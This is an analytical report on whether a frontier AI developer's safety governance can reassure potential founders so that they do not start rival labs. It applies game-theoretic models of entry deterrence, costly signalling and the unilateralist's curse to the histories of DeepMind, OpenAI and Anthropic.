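# Can a frontier AI developer reassure others well enough that they do not found rival labs?

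## The problem of a lab that others do not trust

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models. Several of today's frontier labs exist because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead at the time. This pattern began in 2015, when the leader was DeepMind, a London lab working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Google's co-founder Larry Page had agreed to a "safety council" that included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, one of the people most worried about AI. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Musk dismissed the council after its only meeting, and by December 2015 he had co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

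In this report, an incumbent is a developer already at or near the frontier, and a potential entrant is a person or group that could found or fund a competing frontier lab but has not yet done so. The question is whether an incumbent's safety governance (its boards, charters, outside checks and binding promises) can change a potential entrant's decision to found a competitor. It can do so only by persuading the entrant, and how persuasive a lab is may not reflect how well it behaves. The effect is also hard to test, because labs founded in distrust leave emails and lawsuits behind, while people whom good governance dissuaded from founding one leave no record. The available evidence will therefore tend to make reassurance look less effective than it is.

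Rival labs are a concern because they may push each other to hurry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition gives each AI company a reason to develop faster and spend less on safety than it would otherwise choose. They treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a restraint if the others did, but loses by accepting it alone. They listed five conditions that make such problems easier to solve, the first of which is high trust between developers. All three authors worked at OpenAI, which was itself founded out of distrust. Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and it concerns companies that already compete. Lack of trust can also lead people to found a competitor in the first place.

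### What founding a frontier lab takes

A founder needs money, computing power and researchers, and most of the money goes on computing. In 2015, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, planned to raise only $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and wanted to announce $1 billion. By OpenAI's own account in Fortune (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk came to think that even the announced $1 billion was far too little, and wrote in one email that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

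That email now looks like an underestimate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Staff cost much less than computing. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses to computing for research and training, and $2.7 billion to running models for customers, which leaves under a third for salaries and everything else.

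Starting a lab is far cheaper than keeping one at the frontier. Jeff Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop, which he and three colleagues founded in August 2026, had raised $1.2 billion by December with a team of 43. That would pay for about eleven days of computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A newcomer can avoid some of a leader's costs, though, because much of the leader's spending goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a tenth going on the final runs that produced released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. If followers save on experiments, both shares should be higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's is clearly higher but Z.ai's barely is,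 so how much followers save is unknown.

Four kinds of entrant can still find such sums. Wealthy outsiders can start with their own money, as Musk did in 2015 and as Jeff Bezos has done more recently with Prometheus, one of the companies listed in *The 10 Hottest AI Startups of 2026 (So Far)* (Haranas, 2026). Staff who leave an incumbent can raise money on their reputations, even if they are not famous. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes two researchers who left Anthropic after barely a year and secured a $1 billion valuation. Large firms may already own the computers they need. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest belongs to companies that could use it to train a rival. States can also pay for a lab, and a state that distrusts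 a foreign lab probably also distrusts the government behind it, which a company charter cannot change.

These groups have seen different things: a departing researcher knows how the incumbent behaved in private, while a billionaire on an advisory council knows what the lab chose to present. Their motives also differ, and many foundings have little to do with distrust. Alphabet, Google's parent company and Dean's former employer, invested in Discovery Loop, which would be odd if Dean had left out of alarm at Google's conduct. Reassurance can deter only people who would stay out if they trusted the incumbent, not those who found labs because they see a market or an interesting scientific problem. Founders' public reasons are an uncertain guide to which of them distrust would have moved.

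### Carelessness, seizure of power, and being overruled

People who distrust an AI lab may fear quite different things, and what calms one fear can leave another untouched.

A careless lab may build something dangerous because it is in a hurry or its leaders do not take the danger seriously. Musk had this fear about Page, who called him a "speciesist" during an argument about AI risk for putting humans ahead of digital minds. According to R&D World, Musk later testified that the exchange helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Good conduct answers this fear if others can observe it. Askell and colleagues say such conduct includes testing systems during development, abandoning projects that do not meet a high safety standard, and delaying a release until there is evidence that the system is safe. They also point out that customers can judge little of this, much as airline passengers cannot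 inspect aviation software.

A lab may also use AGI to take power. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". It also quotes two other OpenAI founders as saying Musk worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Evidence of technical care does not address this fear and may even strengthen it, since an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is what a would-be dictator needs. To be reassured, outsiders would have to see limits on the owner, such as a veto held by someone else or a share of the technology that the lab could not take back.

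Even a lab whose leaders are careful and modest may not have final control over its work. DeepMind belonged to Google. Anthropic has no corporate parent, but when it tried to restrict the use of its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon blacklisted it and rivals accepted the "all lawful use" terms it had refused, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. The sincerity of a lab's leaders hardly matters to someone who fears that others will overrule them. Reassuring that person requires a commitment that binds the owners or the government, and a lab can seldom promise anything on a government's behalf.

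A remedy that reassures some outsiders can alarm others. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public, gives a company of the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The 50.1% should comfort an outsider who fears that investors will overrule the founders, but alarm one who fears the founders themselves. The second outsider has to rely on the trust, and neither provision constrains the Pentagon.

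The founder of a rival lab faces the same distrust. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was mainly about whether its leaders could be trusted with a for-profit AI company. Musk by then ran a competing lab, xAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that a number of people probably "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands" either.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each outcome. In a simple example with invented numbers, an incumbent faces one potential entrant who cares only about how AGI turns out. The entrant values a careful incumbent reaching AGI alone at 10 and a reckless one reaching it alone at −10. Founding a rival is worth 2 to the entrant in either case, after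 allowing for the expense and the dangers of a race.

The entrant does not know whether the incumbent is careful, a hidden trait that theorists call the incumbent's type. If the entrant thinks the incumbent is careful with probability *p*, the expected value of staying out is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This is more than 2, the value of founding a lab, only when *p* is above 0.6. At even odds, staying out is worth 0, so the entrant founds the lab.

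The entrant uses Bayes' rule to update *p*, its probability that the incumbent is careful. Suppose the incumbent sets up a safety board. If nine in ten careful labs and eight in ten reckless ones would do so, *p* rises only from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, and the entrant still founds a rival lab. If only three in ten reckless labs would do so, *p* rises to 0.75 and the entrant stays out. Even a board with distinguished members reassures the entrant only to the extent that a reckless lab would have been unlikely to create it.

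Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and binds nobody. It can still be believed when neither side gains by misleading the other, as when two drivers use hand signals on a narrow road. But careful and reckless incumbents would both rather not have a rival, so both will announce that safety comes first, and the announcement does not change *p*.

Promises about the future raise a further difficulty, even when others know everything about the incumbent. Suppose an incumbent promises to share control of AGI after developing it, but keeping sole control will then be worth 100 to it and the penalty for breaking the promise will be 20. It will break the promise, even if it sincerely intends to keep it today. An entrant who foresees this will give the promise no weight now. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten formalized this reasoning as subgame perfection, a test that counts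 a plan as credible only if each step would still be in the player's interest when the time came to take it.

A player who fails the test can sometimes change the situation to pass it. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, gives the old example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy no longer has to wonder whether the army would retreat, because it can't. Schelling describes commitment as "surrendering and destroying options" that would be too tempting in an emergency, and adds that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone spotted an option left open. By that standard, a lab that promises to share AGI "unless circumstances change" has not committed itself, because it has kept the option not to share.

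### Deterrence and reassurance

An incumbent has two ways to keep a rival from appearing. It can deter potential founders by making a new lab look difficult or futile, or reassure them that the danger they would found a lab to counter is small. In the example above, deterrence lowers the payoff of 2 from founding a lab, and reassurance raises *p*. DeepMind seems to have tried deterrence. In an email that Transformer quotes, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it".

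Rival labs are harder to stop once they exist. Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which means making someone do something or stop what they have already begun. Deterrence involves setting up a threat and waiting, while compellence requires acting, setting a deadline and specifying how much compliance is enough, all of which is harder. Before a rival lab exists, the incumbent needs its potential founders only to carry on as they are. Once the lab has staff and investors, the incumbent must persuade them to disband, merge or slow down, and each of those demands raises the question of how far and by when.

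Schelling also held that a threat works only when an assurance comes with it. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Someone who expects to be shot anyway may as well advance quickly. In the example, too, deterrence alone fails against the most frightened entrants. Suppose the counteroffers cut the value of founding from 2 to −3. An entrant who gives the incumbent even odds of being careful now stays out, since staying out is worth 0. But for an entrant who gives the incumbent only one chance in ten of being careful, staying out is worth −8, so founding is still the better choice.

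The stronger a lab is, the harder it is for it to reassure others. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a nationally representative sample of Americans an invented dispute with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so, while a record of restraint made those promises more believable. Citizens judging a foreign power are very different from engineers deciding whether to resign, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is among AI founders. The mechanism still applies to them, because a bigger lead worsens a rival's prospects but also raises the stakes if the leader turns out to be reckless. Suppose a reckless leader is worth −20 to the entrant instead of −10. At even odds that the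 leader is reckless, staying out is then worth −5, so even the discouraged entrant, for whom founding is worth −3, founds a lab.

The assurances in that experiment were promises not to punish a country that complies. Cebul and colleagues distinguish them from what scholars of international relations call strategic reassurance, in which a state tries to convince its adversaries that its intentions are benign and so ease the fear that drives both sides to arm. An AI incumbent mostly needs strategic reassurance. Its potential rivals fear how it will use AGI whether or not they compete, and a promise to leave them alone if they stay out does not address that fear.

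## Deterring entry by strength and by reassurance

In most economic models of entry deterrence, the potential entrant wants only profit, so an established firm keeps it out by making entry look unprofitable. Someone thinking of founding an AI lab because they distrust the incumbent also cares what the incumbent will do if nobody stops it, and some of the standard methods make that person more likely to enter.

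*Strategic Investment*, Ellison's 2022 lecture at MIT, starts from three outcomes that the economist Joe Bain distinguished in 1956. In Bain's terms, entry is "blockaded" if nobody would come in even if the incumbent ignored the threat, "deterred" if the incumbent has to change its behaviour to keep others out, and "accommodated" if keeping them out is impossible or costs more than it is worth. The cost of computing alone blockades entry to the AI frontier for almost everyone, so deterrence matters only for the few who could afford to enter.

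### A threat that nobody believes

Suppose an incumbent earns 2 while it has a market to itself. If a competitor enters, the incumbent can share the market or fight, for instance by selling below cost. The numbers are invented, but they fit the conditions that Kreps and Wilson (1982) set for this game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*.

| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
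| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 0 from sharing and −1 from fighting, so it shares. The entrant foresees this and enters. The incumbent would like to threaten to fight every entrant, and an entrant who believed the threat would stay out. But the threat fails Selten's test of subgame perfection, because the incumbent would do worse by carrying it out after entry.

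*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) examines whether a price war against one competitor can deter the next. A chain has shops in many towns and faces a different potential competitor in each, and the competitors decide one after another whether to enter. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone can work this out beforehand, so a price war in the second-to-last town cannot influence the last competitor, and the chain shares the market there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every competitor enters. Selten saw a "disturbing disagreement" between this logic and the way people would plausibly play. Other economists found several ways a real incumbent can still deter entry.

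### Capacity and contracts

An incumbent can spend money in advance so that fighting a new entrant becomes its best response to entry. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that existing firms deter entry by building enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, even if some of that capacity sits idle when nobody enters. Capacity deters entry partly because the firm cannot undo the investment.

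In the game above, suppose the incumbent first spends 0.8 on extra factory space that it cannot resell and that makes a price war cheaper. Leaving aside the 0.8, which is gone either way, fighting now earns the incumbent 0.3 instead of −1, and sharing still earns 0, so it would fight if the entrant came in. The entrant expects to lose 0.5 by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent ends up with 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 instead of the 0 it would have had from sharing.

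If the extra space had improved the result of fighting only to −0.4, the incumbent would still have preferred to share, and the entrant would have come in. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) emphasizes that what an incumbent does beforehand matters because it affects what the entrant expects to happen after entry. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Dixit showed that Spence's firms held idle capacity only because Spence had let them make threats that were not subgame perfect. An AI incumbent's data centres are a weaker commitment than they look for a related reason. The incumbent can rent the computers to someone else, so owning them does not by itself prove that it would fight a newcomer.

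Contracts with customers can also deter entry, without any threat. Ellison gives an example, due to Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which a product is worth 1 to a buyer and costs the incumbent 0.5 to make. A potential entrant's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the entrant comes in whenever its cost is below 0.5, which is half the time. If the buyer agrees in advance to buy from the incumbent at 0.75 or pay a penalty of 0.5, the entrant must charge no more than 0.25 to win the buyer, so it comes in only a quarter of the time. The buyer loses nothing on average, the incumbent's expected profit rises from 4/16 to 5/16, and the entrant bears the loss.

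### Low prices as evidence

Limit pricing is the practice of charging low prices to keep competitors out. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a low price can affect an entrant's decision if the incumbent knows something the entrant does not, such as its own costs. A well-informed entrant would ignore today's price, because the incumbent can change it the day after the entrant arrives. Before economists used game theory, many assumed that low prices alone could deter entry.

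Suppose an efficient incumbent earns 10 this year at its preferred price and 9 at a low price, while an inefficient one earns 6 at its preferred price and 1 at the low price. Keeping a competitor out is worth 4 next year to either firm. The efficient firm charges the low price because it gives up 1 to gain 4, but the inefficient firm does not, because it would give up 5. An entrant who sees the low price can conclude that the incumbent is efficient and would be hard to beat. If the inefficient firm had to give up only 3, it would charge the low price too, and the entrant could not tell from the price which kind of firm it faced. Roberts and Milgrom found that entry in such markets can be less likely, equally likely or more likely than if the entrant had known the incumbent's costs.

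Bluffing is harder when there are several incumbents. Ramey (1991), in *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, analysed a market in which each incumbent knows how high the industry's costs are and the entrant sees every incumbent's price. The incumbents cannot coordinate a deception, and in the most plausible outcome they do not distort their prices. Something similar probably holds in AI, where an outsider can compare several labs' prices and products to judge how hard it is to reach the frontier.

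### A reputation for fighting

Kreps and Wilson solved Selten's paradox by assuming that entrants see a small chance that the incumbent is "strong", meaning that it gains from a fight, perhaps because its costs are low or because it enjoys being tough. This gives an ordinary incumbent a reason to fight early, because a single surrender would prove that it is not strong and every later competitor would enter. It accepts a loss of 1 now to avoid much larger losses later.

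Even a small chance that the incumbent is strong can keep early competitors out. With the payoffs in the table, the last competitor stays out only if it thinks this chance is above 1/2. The threshold is 1/4 for the second-to-last competitor, 1/8 for the one before that, and about one in a thousand when ten competitors remain. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with pointing out that reputation can survive even when every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it. In a companion paper on predatory pricing, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) cite a discussion of IBM, which seemed to worry that a mild response to makers of compatible equipment would invite more of them.

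The doubt required to deter entry grows as the end of the game approaches. An AI incumbent that expects to reach AGI soon has few future competitors to deter, so by this logic its threats to fight should be least believable when the stakes are highest.

### Openness and fees in the market for AI models

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to companies that sell general-purpose AI models. In the paper, an incumbent sells access to a model, which a customer adapts into a product. The incumbent chooses a fee and a level of openness, which covers documentation, adaptation tools, licensing terms and access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Openness helps the customer now but makes a competing model easier to adopt later. However, the customer also gains experience that is useful only with the incumbent's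 model. The customer stays if this experience is worth at least as much as the help openness gives the rival.

In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the rival decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter. The incumbent can keep the rival out in two ways. It can restrict openness until the rival's expected revenue no longer covers the cost of entry, and then charge a monopoly fee. Or it can post a low fee, fixed by contract for the coming period, so that the rival could not win the customer. The low fee works only because it is binding. Otherwise, the rival would know that the incumbent would raise the fee once the rival had stayed away.

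Which method is available depends on the cost of entry. With the values Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their main model, restricting openness cannot deter a rival whose entry cost is below about 2.8. Above about 7.0, no restriction is needed because entry is never profitable. At a cost of 5, the incumbent does best by holding openness at about 0.78 on a scale that runs to 1.5. If entry is cheap, the incumbent has to rely on the binding low fee or let the rival in.

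These results assume that all the models are about equally capable and that the rival wants licence revenue. Neither assumption fits a lab founded out of fear of the leader. Withholding documentation and weights to shut out competitors could provoke such a founder, because outsiders would use some of that material to judge the leader's conduct. A low licence fee avoids this problem, but it only takes away revenue, which may not be the founder's motive.

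### Why strength can provoke the fearful

A simple rule, with invented numbers, shows what changes when the entrant is afraid. Let *p* be the entrant's credence (its subjective probability) that the incumbent will do serious harm. In the earlier example *p* was the chance that the incumbent was careful, so here a high *p* is bad news. Let *L* be the size of the loss and *d* the share of it that founding a rival lab would avert. Founding also brings a private gain *R*, in money, status or interesting work. It has a cost *C* and adds a danger *E*, because two labs may race. The entrant founds the lab if

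*p* × *d* × *L* + *R* > *C* + *E*.

With *L* = 100, *d* = 0.2, *R* = 2, *C* = 5 and *E* = 3, the condition becomes 20*p* + 2 > 8, so founding a lab is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.30. An entrant whose credence *p* is 0.40 will found one. The incumbent can stop this person either by lowering *p* to 0.30 or by raising the cost *C* from 5 to 7.

The two remedies are not interchangeable, because the methods that raise an entrant's costs tend to raise *p* as well. The chance that an incumbent does serious harm with AGI, *p*, is the chance that it wins the race to AGI multiplied by the chance that it behaves badly after winning. Suppose an entrant puts both at 0.5, so *p* is 0.25 and the entrant stays out. The incumbent then unveils enormous data centres and a much better model, and the entrant raises its estimate of the incumbent's chance of winning to 0.9. That would discourage a profit-seeking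 competitor, but it raises *p* to 0.45, so this entrant founds the lab.

This backfires only if a newcomer still has a chance to make a difference. A stronger incumbent is also harder to restrain, so *d* should fall. In the example, the entrant still goes ahead if *d* falls from 0.2 to 0.15, but stays out if it falls below about 0.13. A moderate lead may therefore be the most provocative, because it is large enough to alarm people but too small to make resistance look hopeless.

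The value of *d* also depends on what the entrant fears. A second lab may be a counterweight to one that wants to seize power. It does much less to reduce the danger from a careless lab, which can cause an accident whether or not it has a competitor. If founding a rival would avert only 5% of the loss, the entrant should stay out under the rule even when harm is certain, because 5 + 2 is less than 8. People who found labs because they think existing ones are careless must therefore believe they can overtake those labs or change how they behave, or else have private reasons too.

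A reputation for toughness is riskier for the incumbent than large data centres are. The chain store profits when competitors suspect that it likes to fight. An AI lab that sues departing staff, or poaches a new lab's researchers to kill that lab, raises the cost of founding a rival but also gives evidence of how its leaders treat people who stand in their way. If this raises the chance of bad behaviour in the example from 0.5 to 0.7 and the chance of winning stays at 0.5, *p* becomes 0.35 and the entrant goes ahead unless the cost has risen by more than 1.

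Kreps and Wilson also studied an entrant who gains from entering even if the incumbent fights, as a very frightened founder might. Someone whose credence in harm is 0.7 expects to avert a loss of 14, so the incumbent would have to raise the cost from 5 to 13 before this person gave up. If the incumbent does not know whether it faces such an entrant, and the entrant does not know whether the incumbent is strong, Kreps and Wilson find that the two may enter a war of attrition. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in, though both are almost certain to lose money at first. Two AI labs in this position may also take shortcuts on safety to hold out, and the public would bear part of the resulting harm.

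The danger from racing, *E*, also depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type", which here means a firm that never stops. The idea comes from Kreps and Wilson's work on the chain-store game, in which a little suspicion of irrationality protects the incumbent's profits. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on a case in which each firm would rather stop if the other did. If trust is low enough, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster comes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and at high levels two rational firms very rarely race forever.

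Low trust in the incumbent should give a cautious founder a reason to stay out, but it can also weaken that reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on how far the leading firm has gone, so a founder who is sure that the incumbent will never stop might conclude that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose *E* counts only if the incumbent would have behaved well. The entrant then multiplies *E* by 1 − *p*, giving it less weight as trust falls. The rule becomes 20*p* + 2 > 5 + 3(1 − *p*), and founding is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.26 instead of 0.30.

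### Founders who would enter anyway

Private gain can make reassurance irrelevant. If *R* is 9 instead of 2, founding a lab is worthwhile even when *p* is 0, since 9 is more than 8. This person would not be kept out even by proof that the incumbent is perfectly virtuous. If *R* is 6, reassurance still matters, but the incumbent has to bring *p* down to 0.10. Reassurance can change the decision only for people whose private gain is less than the cost and the added danger combined, and there are fewer such people when business prospects are better.

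An incumbent can shrink this group without meaning to. Ellison notes that a firm trying to deter entry will limit advertising that enlarges the whole market, because a bigger market attracts competitors. An AI company advertises the whole market when it tells investors that AGI is near and will be worth trillions. This raises *R* for anyone who could found a rival and *L* for anyone who distrusts the company.

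Selfishness also affects the other side of the rule, because someone who ignores the danger that a race poses to others leaves out *E*. With *R* = 2, this lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.15. A founder who would have gone ahead for the money also has a reason to talk about the incumbent's dangers, and may believe in them, since idealistic researchers may join a mission more readily than a business plan. This founder and a frightened one would react differently to good news about the incumbent, but by then the lab usually exists.

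Many founders also need outside money, and their investors may apply a different rule. An investor who does not share the founder's fear leaves out *p* × *d* × *L* and asks only whether the gain exceeds the cost. The standard economics holds for this investor, and a demonstration of the incumbent's strength is a good reason not to invest. An incumbent might therefore do best by reassuring researchers about its conduct while discouraging investors about their returns. But both groups read the same news, and a billionaire who funds a lab out of personal alarm does not need investors. An incumbent can also offer potential founders a licence or a share of its profits, which makes staying out more attractive without a show of strength.

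### Many potential founders

The discussion so far has assumed one potential entrant, but an AI incumbent faces many, any one of whom could start a rival lab. Suppose there are ten, who decide independently, and each stays out with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one will probably enter even though each is likely to stay out. To raise that chance to 90%, the incumbent would have to reassure each of them well enough that they stay out with a probability of about 0.99.

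The person who founds the lab will also tend to be the one with the most negative view of the incumbent, which may be mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some action alone. Each person's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is positive. If *F* is the probability that one person correctly judges a harmful action to be harmful, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it anyway is 1 − *F* to the power *N*.

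Suppose the harm from founding another lab equals one standard deviation of people's errors in estimating its value, a measure of how far their estimates typically stray. If those errors follow a bell curve, one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half, as Bostrom and colleagues calculate, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards acting. The model leaves out private gains, which would make mistaken foundings even more likely.

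Bostrom and colleagues mention a case that resembles the founding of an AI lab out of distrust. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were likely to be working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a bad one, but the case shows that people can start a programme because they fear a rival's, and that their fear can be greater than the evidence warrants.

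A potential founder who understands the unilateralist's curse should require more evidence before acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that people should act only if their own estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act, and 1 when four could. The founder should ask why other capable and well-informed people who see the same incumbent have not founded a lab. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing institutions or to a majority vote among those who could act. They concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who defied their peers, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers under such a rule. They reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than failures. A potential founder also has reason to hesitate before deferring to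 colleagues who stayed at the incumbent, since they may have stayed for the salary.

All these figures assume independent judgements. But potential founders of AI labs read the same news, and many know one another, so their judgements will be correlated. In the extreme case, all ten reason identically from the same facts, and the chance that they all stay out is 90%, the same as for one person. For an intermediate case, suppose the incumbent has a 10% chance of a scandal. Each person has a 45% chance of staying out if it happens and a 95% chance if it does not, which still averages 90%. The chance that nobody founds a lab is then about 54%.

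Correlation changes when new labs appear but not their expected number, which is one in all three cases. When potential founders judge the incumbent independently, labs appear one at a time whatever it does, but when their judgements are correlated, a scandal may produce five or six at once after a long period with none. Correlation therefore makes public good conduct more valuable to an incumbent, because every potential founder sees it at once, and makes a public betrayal far more damaging.

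Correlated judgments increase the chance that nobody founds a beneficial lab. If the incumbent really is dangerous and a new lab would help, at least one of ten independent observers will almost certainly found one. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if founding a lab is as beneficial as it was harmful in the earlier case, the chance that all ten wrongly hold back is far below one in a million. If all ten rely on the same evidence, the chance is 16%.

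## What a costly signal of good intentions can prove

Every potential founder can see an incumbent's good conduct, but a lab that intends to misuse AGI also has reason to behave well until it has AGI. In the earlier example, a safety board reassured the entrant only if few reckless labs would have created one. Signalling theory studies actions that a well-intentioned player would take but a badly intentioned one would not.

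### Separating and pooling

Michael Spence, the economist who also modeled firms building idle capacity to keep entrants out, formalized costly signaling in 1973. In his model, employers cannot see which job applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. As Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Spence assumed that education does not make anyone more productive, so a degree matters only as evidence of ability.

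Suppose half of all job applicants are able. Employers pay 2 to people they think are able and 1 to people they think are not. Getting a degree takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for an able student and 1.5 for a less able one. Only able students get the degree, because the extra 1 in pay outweighs their effort but not the others'. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the types act differently and an observer can tell them apart. If universities lower their standards until the effort falls to 0.2 and 0.4, everyone gets a degree, and the result is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types act the same way. Employers can no longer use the degree to tell who is able, so they pay every graduate the average, 1.5. Students still put in the effort because employers would assume that anyone without a degree is less able and pay them 1.

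A costly signal therefore proves something only if the bad type finds it harder to send or gains less by sending it. A careful AI lab might distinguish itself from a careless one by promising to pass demanding safety tests, since a careless lab would have to redo months of work to pass. It is harder to find a test that would burden a lab planning to seize power more than a well-intentioned one, because the two may be equally good at engineering.

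*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies a related model to AI developers. In the model, a sender sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages, and a receiver uses the message to guess the result. If both gain when the guess is right, they settle on a shared code through trial and error, and they tend to use the costlier message for the less likely result. Rosenstock concludes that a company's statement of ethical principles has no fixed meaning. It becomes informative only if companies that make such statements reliably behave better, and it stops being informative once companies learn to make them insincerely. The basic model assumes that both sides want the receiver to learn the truth, but an untrustworthy incumbent does not.

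### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can make its messages costly. It can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money at once. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish its leaders for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. An honest sender has another reason to tie its hands, because it will keep its commitment and so avoid the punishment.

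Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost, which it pays over time whether or not it ever defends its ally. A government that builds bomb shelters pays what Quek calls a reducible cost, because it recovers some of the expense if it goes to war.

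| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What an AI developer might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Spend money on safety research |
| Instalment | Over time, whatever it does later | Delay a finished model, or give up revenue from a risky product every year |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Sign a contract with a heavy penalty for breach |
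| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Place assets in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them until the lab has kept its word |

Company charters and trusts are also attempts to tie a lab's hands.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used these categories to interpret what AI companies do. Anthropic had held back its Claude model until another company released a similarly capable one. CSET counted the delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid a frantic race. Anthropic did lose sales, but a lab that expected to gain more than that from a reputation for caution would also have waited, whatever its intentions. CSET also warned that signals can confuse some audiences, and that the openness they require can conflict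 with privacy and security.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
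| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

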